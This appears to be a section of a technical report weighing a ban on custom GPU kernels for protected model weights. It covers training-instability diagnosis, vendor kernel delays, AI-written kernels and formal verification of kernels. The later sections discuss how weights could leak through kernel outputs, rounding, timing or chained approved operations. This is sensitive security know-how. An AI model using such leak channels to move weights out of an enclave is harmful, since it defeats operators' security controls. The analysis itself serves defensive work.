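The researchers froze the model after 33.6 billion tokens of training and ran it on eight documents. In the two worst layers, they recomputed attention's backward pass in 32-bit precision and left the forward pass unchanged. The median gradient norm fell from 5,354 to 18, so nearly all of the gradient had been numerical error. A full ban would allow this test, which would take little compute even for a very large model because it needs only a few documents and layers.

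Repairing the kernel took two changes, both of which a full ban would forbid. The forward pass combined two steps of the softmax in a single rounded operation, and separating them stopped the blow-up. But on inputs captured from the two layers, the median error in the query gradients was still 219% of the gradients' size. The backward pass rounded the gradients of the scores to 16 bits, so they no longer added up to zero in each row as they would in exact arithmetic. A correction inside the kernel reduced the error to 0.34% and lengthened the training step by 4.7%.

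Relying on vendor kernels would not have avoided the fault. On the same inputs, NVIDIA's cuDNN had an error of about 220%, similar to the half-repaired kernel's.

The study also shows why a lab could not rely on a small model outside the enclave for this work. In three 102-million-parameter models, attention gradients stayed close to the 32-bit reference at the normal learning rate. Qiu and Yao's fix had worked on GPT-2, but when Chen, Dong and colleagues used the released code to train the larger model, which is only a few times the size of GPT-2, the fix made training stall. If two scores tie at 100, the fix subtracts 200 from each, which leaves weights of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, too small for the kernel to handle properly.

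### The largest attention score

Very large attention scores often accompany these failures. *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's report on a trillion-parameter model, describes QK-clip, a method for limiting these scores. In an earlier training run of a 53-billion-parameter model, the largest scores quickly passed 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable.

After each training step, QK-clip compares the largest score each head produced, S, with a threshold τ, which the team set at 100. If S is larger, QK-clip multiplies the head's query weights and key weights each by √(τ/S). For example, when S is 400, both sets of weights are halved, and the same inputs would then give a score of 100. (The rule differs slightly for the parts of a key that several heads share.) The team trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

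Rescaling the weights takes only standard operations, but fused kernels normally do not return S. There may be a way around this. The one number per row that FlashAttention saves for its backward pass is the logarithm of the row's sum of exponentials, L. If N tokens are visible, then:

largest score ≤ L ≤ largest score + ln N

For 8,192 tokens, ln N is about 9, so L would be close enough for a threshold of 100. Under a full ban, this works only if the approved kernel returns L to the program.

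A lab could also measure the scores on a sample of text. *MUON-RT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, measured them for every head using 24 prompts. The measurements showed that a threshold of 100 would have clipped about 27 heads whose scores are large by design, so the paper's QK-clip baseline used a separate threshold for each head.

Another option is to normalize the queries and keys before computing the scores, which does not require knowing S. In *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025), normalization did slightly better than QK-clip at a low learning rate, and QK-clip became unstable at high ones. *Kimi K2* explains that normalization does not suit the model's type of attention, which never forms the full keys during text generation.

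Limiting the scores can also hide a faulty kernel. In Chen, Dong and colleagues' runs, typical scores in one layer reached about 50,000 with FlashAttention-3 but stayed below 10 with accurate gradients. The kernel's errors caused the growth, and clipping the scores alone would not have fixed them.

### Monitoring weight updates

In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for attention faults using only the model's weights. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with eight billion parameters, one billion active per token. In some runs, they damaged attention's backward pass by cutting O and dO to two, one or zero fraction bits.

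If Qiu and Yao's explanation is right, such a fault should cause the change in the weights to become concentrated in a few directions over time. Errors that point the same way grow in proportion to the number of samples, n, while random errors grow only in proportion to √n.

To detect this, the monitor subtracts the weights of 500 steps earlier from the current ones and calculates the singular values, σᵢ, of the difference. These show how strongly the change acts in each independent direction. One formula turns them into an effective number of directions:

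effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² ÷ Σσⱼ²

Four equal singular values give 4. If one direction has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, the result is 1.18.

At step 15,000 of the run with zero fraction bits, the effective number was 87% of its value in a healthy run. A second measure, which compares the total with the strongest direction, was 51% of its healthy value. For the weights themselves, the same two measures were at 97% and 96%. The loss and gradient norm were still falling at that point, and the loss did not start rising until about step 19,000.

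With one fraction bit, the loss began to rise at step 36,000. Tracking the product of the query and key weights helped here, because attention scores depend on these weights only through their product. At step 35,000, the effective number for changes in the product was 26% below the healthy run's, compared with 17% below for the separate weights.

The calculation uses standard linear algebra and needs no change to the kernel. A lab that saves its weights every few hundred steps could run this calculation inside the enclave and send out one number per head.

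It is less certain that the monitor would catch a real fault. Huang and colleagues knew the mechanism in advance and injected errors much coarser than ordinary 16-bit rounding. They also compared each damaged run with a healthy run at the same settings, which a lab would not have for its largest model. Healthy updates can be concentrated too, so the lab would have to use smaller or earlier runs to judge what is normal. Even a correct alarm would only narrow the fault to attention, without identifying the rounding step responsible.

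A second monitor calculates, for each token, the entropy of the router's probabilities, −Σ p ln p. With 128 experts, this ranges from 0, when one expert has all the probability, to 4.85, when all have equal shares. The total load can look balanced even when each token relies almost entirely on one expert, because that expert can differ between tokens. At the highest learning rate tested, entropy fell early and stayed low, even though the training loss included a term to balance the load.

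Router probabilities are usually ordinary arrays, so a compiled step can return their average entropy as an extra output. Comparing router entropy with the effective number for the query–key product helps locate a fault. At step 15,000 of the run with zero fraction bits, router entropy was within 0.6% of its healthy value, while the effective number had fallen by about 13%.

### Triggers and underlying causes

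The text that triggers a loss spike may not be the reason a model is unstable. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, using small models whose loss spiked and then recovered. Ignoring as few as 0.2% of tokens, chosen for their high loss, removed the visible spikes but made the models learn less well. Skipping the batches that triggered spikes and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only delayed the next spikes. K2-Horizon's repeated restarts may show the same pattern, since new spikes appeared soon after the run got past the first.

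The study mainly examines a slower failure, in which a model trains normally for a long time and then deteriorates permanently. The cause was in the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The Adam optimizer gradually shifts all these scores together. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But 16-bit numbers are spaced farther apart as they get larger. Scores of 2.0 and 2.3 are distinct, but after a shift of 200 both round to 202.

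In 28-million-parameter models, an output layer stored and computed in 16 bits failed first. One using the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers failed later, and a 32-bit layer stayed stable in all five runs. The researchers recomputed the scores in 32 bits from the same inputs and found that the rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

A full ban would allow all of these tests and the remedies, which also need only ordinary framework code. A lab can penalize large scores, subtract the average output embedding after each step, or train the output layer with a simpler optimizer. Each prevented the failure and kept the rounding error small. But Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues used models of at most 1.4 billion parameters and raised the learning rate to provoke spikes, so frontier runs may fail for other reasons.

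### Diagnosis without callbacks or kernel edits

A lab without callbacks or kernel edits could still find and fix many faults in the output layer and routers. For attention, it could replay a failing step, return the suspect layer's inputs and output gradients, and compare the vendor kernel's results with a 32-bit calculation. This would work even though NVIDIA does not publish the source code of most cuDNN kernels.

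It might also be possible to study the kernel outside the enclave. For one layer of K2-Horizon's largest model and a sequence of 8,192 tokens, the queries, keys, values and output gradients take up about 235 megabytes. Sending them out of the enclave would take 39 minutes at a limit of 100 kilobytes a second. Outside researchers could then test modified kernels on this data without access to the weights, much as Chen, Dong and colleagues compared kernels on eight sets of captured inputs. The lab would have to guard against someone hiding weights in the data, but 235 megabytes is only 0.03% of the model's size.

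A lab can use captured inputs to check that a new kernel calculates accurate gradients, but it has to train with the kernel to learn whether a long run stays stable, and a full ban forbids that for protected weights. Until the vendor released a repair, the lab could lower the learning rate, limit the attention scores or run the faulty layer unfused. The wait could be long even for a known error. FlashAttention's developers added an optional fix for the forward-pass rounding problem to FlashAttention-2 in March 2024, but FlashAttention-3 still lacked it in September 2026, according to Chen, Dong and colleagues.

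## How vendors, compilers and AI models could supply the missing kernels

A lab under a full ban would have to wait for a chip maker or a vetted compiler to supply each new kernel. NVIDIA has often caught up with important research kernels within a year or two, but mostly by adopting ideas others had already published. It cannot do that for designs a lab keeps secret. AI models can now write kernels that match or beat expert ones, which could speed up NVIDIA's work but also increases what a lab would give up under a ban.

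### How long NVIDIA takes

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for cuDNN list each version's features but not its release date, so several dates in the table are the latest possible ones. Those dates are based on a May 2024 post in which NVIDIA described cuDNN 9, and on *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI-written kernels, which used version 9.19.1 in March 2026.

| Technique | First published | NVIDIA's version | Lag |
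|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | cuDNN 8.9.7 or earlier, by May 2024 | At most 2 years |
| FlashAttention-2 | July 2023 | cuDNN 9, by May 2024 | At most 10 months |
| FlashAttention-4 | March 2026 | cuDNN 9.13.1, before the paper | None |
| Grouped expert multiplication (MegaBlocks) | November 2022 | cuDNN 9.18, by March 2026 | At most 3 years 4 months |
| Block-scaled 8-bit multiplication (DeepSeek-V3) | December 2024 | cuDNN 9.11, by March 2026 | At most 15 months |
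| Communication between experts (DeepEP) | February 2025 | NCCL, March 2026, experimental | About a year |

The lag for grouped multiplication is probably overstated, because NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.9 of Transformer Engine already list a form of it for training. Frameworks can also add a kernel before the vendor's library does, as PyTorch 2.0 did when it included FlashAttention in March 2023, ten months after the first paper. Conversely, a framework can take some time to adopt a vendor's kernel. In May 2024, PyTorch's ordinary uncompiled mode did not yet use cuDNN's attention, although XLA could already substitute it for attention written in JAX or PyTorch.

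A vendor's first version of a kernel is not always usable. cuDNN 9.13.0 added attention sinks, which let an attention head put some of its attention weight on no token, as in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. On Blackwell chips, the forward pass could return wrong outputs for large inputs until NVIDIA fixed it in 9.13.1, and a lab under a ban could not have patched the kernel itself.

How much a lab loses by waiting for a kernel depends on how much time the kernel would save. NVIDIA's Hybrid-EP made training 5% to 10% faster than standard all-to-all in some of the tests described earlier. A lab that waited a year for a gain of that size would lose the equivalent of 17 to 33 days of training on all its chips. A year without any practical kernel for a new kind of layer could do more harm, by stopping research on that layer altogether.

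### Vendor kernels that began as research kernels

The lags for attention are short partly because of custom work. NVIDIA expected cuDNN 9.13.1 to run several forms of attention 5% to 10% faster on Blackwell, and credited some of the gain to optimizations "inspired by the Flash Attention v4 implementation". The earlier estimate that a vendor-only rule would add about 6% to a training step therefore depends on people outside the vendor's library team continuing to write custom kernels.

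NVIDIA and outside researchers have borrowed from each other. According to NVIDIA, Tri Dao used a fused attention kernel from its APEX library as the starting point for FlashAttention. NVIDIA then wrote its own faster version. In a 2024 test on eight H200s, turning on 16-bit attention in NVIDIA's cuDNN library made fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 1.11 times as fast. So NVIDIA's engineers can improve on a published idea, and they would presumably have made some progress without one, though this history gives no good way to estimate how much.

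A supporter of the ban could reply that, if it covered only protected weights, outside researchers could keep publishing kernels and labs could keep testing their own on small models. This reply is strong for attention kernels, since FlashAttention began as academic research and the TLX kernel that beat FlashAttention-4 came from Meta and Colfax Research. It is weaker for DeepSeek's block-scaled multiplication and DeepEP kernels, which DeepSeek needed to train its own largest models. A lab that could not use such kernels on its largest models would have less reason to develop them.

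Secret designs are a bigger problem for this reply. The cuDNN notes mention attention for "DeepSeek use cases", GPT-OSS-style sinks and MuonClip, the optimizer from *Kimi K2* that includes QK-clip. Their developers had published all of these designs. (cuDNN 9.13.1 can return the largest attention score for each head and sequence, so a lab using QK-clip with it would not need the workarounds described earlier.) NVIDIA also plans to open-source kernels "based on customer needs", according to its *cuDNN Frontend (FE)*. But a lab with an unpublished layer would have to reveal it to a supplier that also serves its competitors, or do without a fast kernel.

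cuDNN does leave some room for private variants. A program can give it a graph with arbitrary elementwise operations between the first matrix multiplication and the softmax, and the library tries to run the whole graph in one fused kernel. A lab could change its attention scores this way without telling NVIDIA. It could not introduce a new recurrent layer or a new pattern of data movement.

The best evidence on in-house kernels comes from recommendation models. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), a paper on training at Meta with AMD chips, describes a "long tail of custom kernels tailored to individual models". One of these kernels, used in ranking models, initially took twice as long in its backward pass on AMD's MI350X as on NVIDIA's B200. Tuning cut its time from 32 to 14 milliseconds and raised the whole model's training throughput by 25%. A run that takes 90 days with the tuned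 kernel would take about 112 without it. Frontier labs publish little about their kernels, so it is hard to tell whether they have a similar long tail.

### What compilers do not find by themselves

Compilers could fill part of this gap, since a lab can compile a secret design without showing it to anyone. But they apply rewriting rules that people wrote, which works well for fusion and much less well for finding a different algorithm that produces the same result.

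Muon, an optimizer that several recent models use, gives a clear example. For each gradient matrix X it repeats this update five times, with fixed numbers a, b and c at each step:

R = XXᵀ

X ← (aI + bR + cR²)X

*D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses matrices of 4,096 × 11,008, so R is much smaller than X. Ordinary code computes R from X and then updates X at every step, which takes ten multiplications in all involving the large matrix. The expert version updates R directly and combines several polynomials into one small matrix before applying the result to X. It needs only four large multiplications, but more small ones.

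The two versions give identical answers in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors build up in 16-bit arithmetic, so the expert version rebuilds R from X once, after the second step. A compiler would have to find the algebraic rewrite and then decide how much rounding error the optimizer can tolerate, which the program does not specify.

The TLX attention kernel contains a similar change. The backward pass normally divides every softmax weight by its row's total. Stashuk and colleagues instead multiply each token's output gradient by the reciprocal of that total, once, before the main loop. For 8,192 tokens and vectors of length 128, this cuts the scalings per head from 67 million to about one million. It works because the later steps are linear in the output gradient, but it changes the rounding.

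Other gains come from scheduling a kernel's threads, registers and memory, and the best choices change with each chip generation. Compilers eventually adopt experts' techniques, as Flashlight did with the running softmax, but they too follow the researchers, usually after some delay.

### Kernels written by AI

AI models can search for both kinds of improvement. An early example was AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and automatic tests select the best ones. Google reported that AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication kernel for its Gemini models 23% faster and cut their training time by 1%, which suggests the kernel had taken about 5% of that time. The system also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by 32%, according to *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a paper on coding agents for kernels.

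In AVO, an NVIDIA project, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on attention for seven days without human help. It tried more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions of the kernel. The kernel had been checking whether it needed to rescale its running totals, as described earlier, and the check forced threads to wait for one another. The agent removed the check and made the kernel always calculate a scaling factor, using 1 when no change was needed. This change produced the largest single gain, speeding up unmasked attention by 8.1%.

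Later the agent found that one group of threads had run out of registers while another had some to spare. It moved a few to the first group and gained another 2.1%. Experts spend months on adjustments like these.

The table compares AVO with more recent results.

| System | Hardware | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVO, March 2026 | B200 | cuDNN 9.19.1, forward attention | Up to 3.5% faster |
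| AVO, March 2026 | B200 | FlashAttention-4, forward attention | Up to 10.5% faster |
| JustGoal, October 2026 | B200 | Open-source libraries, 10 operations | Faster on 8, at 0.77 to 2.34 times their speed |
| GPT-6 Astra in D2K-Bench, October 2026 | B200 | Expert kernels, 26 tasks | 15% faster on average |
| ForgeKernel, November 2026 | H100 and B200 | Expert libraries, 22 configurations | As fast or faster on 18, and 1.6% faster on average |

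The simplest of these systems, *JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), gave a general coding agent a target speed and a chip, told it not to read any existing implementation, and left it to build its own tests. Using mainly Claude Fable 5.1, the agent beat FlashAttention-4's backward pass by 14% on average but reached only 77% of FlashAttention-4's speed in the forward pass. AVO's kernel reached 118% on the same forward-pass tests.

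AI models have quickly become better at writing kernels. One simple set-up was tested with three models on four operations, with 24 hours per kernel. It reached 0.51 times the speed of the reference kernels with Claude Opus 4.8, 0.67 times with Opus 5 and 1.18 times with Fable 5.1. The references were not easy to beat, since they were FlashAttention-4 and kernels from a 2026 contest.

*ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to design the kernel and another to write it. The agents can time and disassemble an existing kernel but cannot read its source code. A good kernel they produce can become the reference for the next attempt. For one form of attention, two further rounds raised the lead over the expert library from 0.3% to about 15%. On 30 October 2026, ForgeKernel's submissions ranked first in a public contest track with 26 kernels on a B200 and beat the scoring baseline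 on 647 of 660 workloads.

Training needs a backward pass as well as a forward pass, but AVO's attention kernel has only a forward pass, and most of the other tests cover forward passes or text generation. The agents also do best when each kernel handles a single input shape. When one JustGoal run had to cover every shape in a benchmark, its speed fell from 1.18 to 0.71 times the reference. This is a bigger problem for research that keeps changing input shapes than for a large training run, which repeats a few shapes for weeks.

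A short accuracy test would not show whether JustGoal's backward kernel is safe for a long training run. The kernel, written for one attention shape, was 1.27 times as fast as FlashAttention-4, but it stored some intermediate gradients in 16 bits. It passed the official test with errors at 20% to 33% of the allowed limit. However, the training failure that Chen, Dong and colleagues studied came partly from rounding the same gradients, and it appeared only after 25 billion tokens.

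### What the AI results owe to experts

These systems still benefit from human advice. In D2K-Bench, Li and colleagues gave agents written explanations of the expert's design but none of its code. The table shows the average speed of the agents' kernels as a percentage of the expert kernels' speed.

| Model | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 115% | 143% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 99% |
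| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 86% |

On average, the idea for the algorithm helped most, and advice on data flow and low-level tricks added smaller gains. The advice helped even the model that was already ahead of the experts. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a contest in which kernels from fully autonomous agents were also slower than those made with expert help.

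In the same benchmark, the plain PyTorch code that defined the right answers ran about 42 times slower than the expert kernels. This figure is not an estimate of how much a ban would slow training, because the tasks were chosen for their large possible gains and a lab would use better compiled code. But it suggests that on some problems, having an optimized kernel can make a far larger difference than the few percent that separate good attention kernels.

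AI systems may also depend on published kernels. AVO's agent could read the source code of FlashAttention-4. When the team removed this and the agent's other reference material in tests on two different operations, the kernels it wrote took 2% and 14% longer to run. Even without reference files, an agent's model has probably learned from public kernel code. If researchers stopped publishing new ideas, AI-written kernels might improve more slowly, though the Fable 5.1 results suggest they would still improve.

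### Whether AI makes a ban cheaper

AI makes a ban less harmful to research that uses published designs. NVIDIA can use agents to write the kernels it ships, and AVO shows that it already uses them to write kernels in research. The agent spent seven days on a kernel for standard attention, then adapted it in 30 minutes to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. If NVIDIA worked this way routinely, the wait for a kernel for a new variant would depend mostly on testing and release schedules.

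AI increases the harm a ban would do to research on secret designs. Until recently, a lab needed scarce specialists to write a fast kernel for an unusual layer, so many such kernels would not have been written even without a ban. Now a researcher can ask an AI agent to write one. In one ForgeKernel test, an agent had about 24 hours to write a kernel for a complicated form of sparse attention from DeepSeek-V4.1. Its kernel was 5.3% faster than DeepSeek's own, which it could neither read nor run. After a second day, its kernel was 15.5% faster.

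Meta applied a similar approach to dozens of kernels in production. It had a success rate above 80% and took about a tenth of the usual development time. A lab under a full ban could write kernels like these for its secret designs but could not run them on protected weights.

A rule that allowed approved languages would recover only part of this loss. In another JustGoal test, the agent began writing a recurrent layer in Triton and estimated that the layer's runtime could not get below about 146 microseconds. It switched to CUDA and then to Blackwell's newest matrix instructions, which cut the runtime to about 96 microseconds. Under a Triton-only rule, the layer would have taken about 1.5 times as long.

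A lab might try to avoid the problem by putting an AI model inside a vetted compiler. CAKE, a system that Chen, Peng and colleagues include in their comparison, already lets agents edit a program in the compiler's own intermediate form, and the compiler checks the result before building the kernel. If such kernels counted as compiler-generated, a full ban would allow much of what researchers want to write. But a language model does not follow a fixed set of rewriting rules that someone could vet, so the lab would have to rely on checking each finished kernel, whether a person or a model wrote it.

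## What automated checks can prove about a kernel

A lab that checks finished kernels would want to know that each one stays within its permitted memory, computes what it should, and leaks nothing through its outputs or running time. For kernels with regular memory access, existing tools can prove memory safety in milliseconds and can often prove that the results are right apart from rounding. The tools do not rule out leaks that occur through timing or when several approved kernels run together.

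### Honeycomb's proof of memory safety

Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, describe a system that lets applications share a GPU without trusting one another. Before a kernel can run, a validator has to prove that it cannot write outside its own application's memory. The validator works in four steps:

1. It decodes the kernel's machine code and works out where each value comes from and which instructions can follow one another. It rejects kernels that read uninitialized registers or compute their own jump targets.
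2. For each instruction that reads or writes memory, it expresses the address as a linear function of the thread's position and any loop counters.
3. It uses the limits on those numbers to find the range of possible addresses, and compares this with the permitted region.
4. If it cannot prove that an address stays in range, the developer has to add a check that runs inside the kernel.

For example, a kernel that fills an array might contain a single write, base[tid] = b. Here base is the array's address, tid is the thread's number and b is the value to store. If the kernel runs in 128 blocks of 256 threads and each number takes four bytes, then:

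address = base + 4 × (256 × block + thread)

The block number is at most 127 and the thread number at most 255, so the last write starts 131,068 bytes after base and ends at 131,072. The kernel comes with a condition that base must be at least 131,076 bytes below the top of the permitted region, which prevents any thread from writing past the top. Honeycomb checks this condition at launch, when the value of base is known.

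An automated check can't prove that an access such as a[b[i]] stays within the array, because the index is read from memory and could be any number. The kernel has to compare the index with the array's limits at run time.

Mai and colleagues tested 23 applications on an AMD RX 6900 XT, a consumer graphics card. Inference with BERT, a language model, took 2% longer and needed no runtime checks. Fine-tuning GPT-2 with nanoGPT needed checks on 44 of 7,202 memory instructions but took no longer. The training program's sorting kernels needed checks because they use indirect addresses, but these kernels account for less than 0.02% of its running time. The validator took at most about 30 milliseconds per kernel, so a lab could run it on every kernel it compiles.

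A badly placed check can cause a larger slowdown. One benchmark ran 19% slower, mostly because of a single check inside a nested loop, and moving the check to the outer loop removed the slowdown. Across all 23 applications, running times ranged from 11% shorter to 27% longer than normal, although much of the difference came from Honeycomb's driver and its encryption of data transfers.

The design does not cover denial-of-service attacks or side channels, which reveal data through effects such as timing or power use. It also treats most of an application's memory as one region. A training program's weights would normally share that region with its other arrays, so a kernel that passed could still read weights it did not need. A lab could apply the same arithmetic to a separate range for each array, but many kernels need the weights for their computations.

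### Comparing a kernel with a trusted version

A kernel can stay within its memory and still give wrong answers. An equivalence checker looks for such errors by comparing the kernel with a simpler one the lab trusts. It runs both on symbols instead of numbers, so each output becomes a formula, and then tries to prove that the formulas agree for every possible input.

Take a softmax over two scores, x₁ and x₂. A plain kernel and one that subtracts the maximum, m, would produce these formulas for the first weight:

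- plain: exp(x₁) ÷ (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂))
- with the maximum subtracted: exp(x₁ − m) ÷ (exp(x₁ − m) + exp(x₂ − m))

The factor exp(−m) appears in every term of the longer formula and cancels, so the two kernels are equivalent. An ordinary test would show only that they agree on the scores tested.

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Volta, the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. Volta proved that several FlashAttention-style kernels match plain attention, taking under three minutes for each. The paper also proved that this kind of comparison always has a definite answer when the formulas are sums of terms, each a polynomial multiplied by the exponential of a polynomial.

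Three newer projects cover more kernels or treat arithmetic more strictly. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) checks kernels from open-source libraries. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) presents Dirigo and applies it to AI-written kernels that had already passed ordinary tests. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026), AI agents wrote kernels together with proofs that a computer could check.

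| Project | Kernels | Result | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | 26 benchmark comparisons | All proved | Ignored |
| RACER | 2,408 library kernels | 70.5% proved, 8.2% flagged for inspection, 20.7% impossible to run, 0.6% timed out | Ignored |
| Dirigo | 6,988 AI-written kernels | 8.6% wrong, 48% with no fault found (including 24% proved in full), 44% without a verdict | Ignored |
| Browne and colleagues | 30 selected basic operations | 22 proved correct and safe with Claude Opus 5, 11 with GPT-5.6 Terra | Modelled for 32-bit numbers |

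Vu and Tan found 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown, and some would be easy to miss in testing. One kernel produced the 64 correct outputs that its test checked, then wrote another 4,032 values past the end of the array. Another added a small constant where it should have subtracted it, and the error was too small for its test to detect. They judged that even testing every possible input would have found only 47 of the 82 bugs. NVIDIA's memory-checking tool found 18.

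These tools look for mistakes, but a lab defending against a state would also have to consider sabotage. Dirigo is fast because it takes one output at a time and checks it for all inputs. Of the 226 faults it found this way, 218 showed up at the first output. A deliberate fault could affect far fewer outputs, so the lab would need to check every one. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that checking every output would take under an hour for 58% of the kernels in which they found no fault, but up to seven years for the slowest.

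The proofs also apply only to the array sizes and launch settings that someone checked. A lab would have to approve a kernel together with those settings and refuse to run it with any others. Volta's tests covered only one block of threads per kernel, on the assumption that the other blocks behave the same way. That assumption is reasonable for code written in good faith but not for code from an attacker.

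### Asynchronous copies and data-dependent addresses

Honeycomb's validator reads machine code for one family of AMD chips. On NVIDIA chips, the newer equivalence checkers read PTX, which Vu and Tan describe as the lowest-level instruction set that NVIDIA documents publicly. Vu and Tan also mention M2K, a 2026 system that checks the memory safety of CUDA kernels without fixing the array sizes in advance. M2K infers limits on a kernel's arguments by running the model that uses the kernel.

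Many kernels for recent data-centre chips copy data asynchronously, requesting a block of data and doing other work until it arrives. A checker must then track when the data is ready as well as where it goes. Volta does not handle the synchronization needed when some threads load data while others compute, which the fastest attention kernels depend on. RACER handles common forms of asynchronous copying by withholding the data until the kernel has waited for it, and rejects kernels that use it too early. But its tests used a version of NVIDIA's compiler that predates Blackwell, so they do not cover kernels such as FlashAttention-4 that rely on Blackwell's matrix instructions.

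Data-dependent addresses remain a bigger obstacle. Volta and Dirigo require every address and branch to be independent of the values in the arrays, and such dependence is one reason RACER could not run a fifth of its kernels. Driscoll and colleagues give expert selection in a mixture-of-experts model as an example of what Volta cannot check. The same restriction would probably exclude DeepSeek's sparse attention, which fetches the blocks selected for each token, and DeepEP, which sends each token where the router directs it. These kernels would be among the hardest to replace under a ban.

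Runtime checks could still keep such kernels from reading or writing outside their arrays. A token's vector is stored in one piece, so a single comparison could cover thousands of numbers, and the checks might add little running time. They would not show that a kernel selects the right blocks or sends tokens to the right experts, so the lab would have to rely on ordinary tests for that.

### Rounding errors

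Volta, RACER and Dirigo treat numbers as exact. Otherwise they would reject most fast kernels, because reordering a sum changes how it rounds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1.

Treating arithmetic as exact hides faults that can ruin a long training run. The FlashAttention-3 errors that made a 450-million-parameter model unstable came from rounding within a mathematically correct calculation, so a checker that ignores rounding would probably have accepted the kernel. RACER also accepts a kernel whose threads add to the same total in any order. DeepSeek had to make its own kernels add in a fixed order so that training runs were repeatable.

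Browne and colleagues avoid this problem by reasoning about actual 32-bit floating-point numbers. Their method caught a kernel that returned negative zero where the reference returned positive zero, a difference most tests would miss. The proof handles exponentials without calculating them, by requiring the kernel and the reference to apply the same exponential function to the same number. It assumes that both versions of the function round alike.

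Such a strict standard suits simple kernels better than fast ones. The order of a sum is part of the specification, so a kernel that adds the same numbers in a more efficient order fails. The proof of correct results covers a translation of the kernel that runs one thread at a time, so a separate proof has to show that the real threads do not interfere with each other. With Claude Opus 5, the agents proved correct results for all 30 problems but safety for only 23. A kernel can be safe even if its safety proof fails. In one case, the checker accepted a kernel that was already safe once the agent had stated the sizes of the arrays.

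A lab could therefore prove that a new attention kernel computes the correct formula in exact arithmetic, and separately measure its rounding error on inputs captured from a real run.

### Leaks through outputs and timing

An equivalence proof partly shows that a kernel's outputs carry no hidden information. If every output matches the reference up to rounding for all inputs, and the kernel writes nowhere else, any extra information would have to be in the rounding. However, the proof doesn't show that the reference function should be allowed. A kernel that copies an array exactly is correct even if the array contains weights, so someone still has to decide which functions the lab should allow and where their results may go.

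Timing leaks are harder to rule out. Honeycomb leaves side channels out of its threat model, and the equivalence checkers do not model running time. If a kernel's branches and memory addresses never depend on the data, the data has fewer ways to affect its running time. A lab that accepted only such kernels would get some protection against timing leaks, but not a proof, since power use and clock speed might still vary with the values being processed. It would also lose the routing and sparse-attention kernels that depend on the data by design.

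### Combining approved operations

Checking kernels one at a time cannot prevent the leak described earlier, in which someone combines individually approved kernels. Training needs operations that read weights, copy arrays and move data between chips, so a lab cannot refuse them all. A full ban on custom kernels would not prevent the leak either, because vendor libraries also supply these operations.

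The SL5 draft suggests either checking the order of kernels or running only verified fused kernels. For the order check, the draft's *Security Architecture Overview* cites a research prototype called Ascend-CC.

*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype for Huawei's Ascend 910A, an AI accelerator. The host sends the chip a list of tasks, each of which identifies a kernel's binary code, inputs and working memory. Before running the model, the chip checks the list and the binaries, so a compromised host cannot add or change a task. The chip also cuts off the host's access to the chip's memory before decrypting the model, and encrypts the results before restoring access.

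The protection added 0.028% to inference time with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 0.91% with a 125-million-parameter model. Like Honeycomb, the design does not address side channels or denial of service. Dhar and colleagues tested it on inference but not on training.

Ascend-CC can show that the chip ran the approved sequence of kernels, but a person or another tool has to check whether that sequence is harmless. These checks might be manageable for a large training run, which repeats nearly the same step for weeks. They would burden interpretability research and small experiments more, because each new question can change the sequence even if it contains no new kernels. Researchers who used only vendor kernels would also have to wait for them.

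Fusing kernels leaves fewer pieces for anyone to combine and would not require new features from the chip maker. But larger kernels are harder to verify. Volta's time to compare formulas grows faster than the number of instructions each thread runs. In Browne and colleagues' tests with Claude Opus 5, the agents proved safety for five of eight plain matrix multiplications, but only three of seven that were fused with the operations after them. Fusing an expert layer with its communication, as Mixture-of-Kittens does, would also introduce the data-dependent addresses that current equivalence checkers cannot handle.

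### Whether compiled kernels are safer

A full ban would rely on a vetted compiler to produce trustworthy kernels, but compilers have bugs too. In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic traced some poor responses from its Claude models to a bug in the XLA compiler for TPUs. An operation that picks the most likely next tokens sometimes returned wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, which made the bug difficult to find. Volta could not have checked this operation because it belongs to the same class as expert selection.

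Even a compiler that works as intended can change a model's outputs slightly, because fusing operations can change the rounding. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, compiled three image classifiers with three standard compilers, on a CPU and on a GPU. On 100 test images, all 18 combinations changed the numerical outputs, by at most about one part in a million, but none changed a classification.

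These faults and deviations show that vetting a compiler gives only limited assurance about any particular kernel it generates. Full assurance would require vetting it for every program researchers might later compile. The faults and deviations affect accuracy, so they are not evidence that compilers leak weights.

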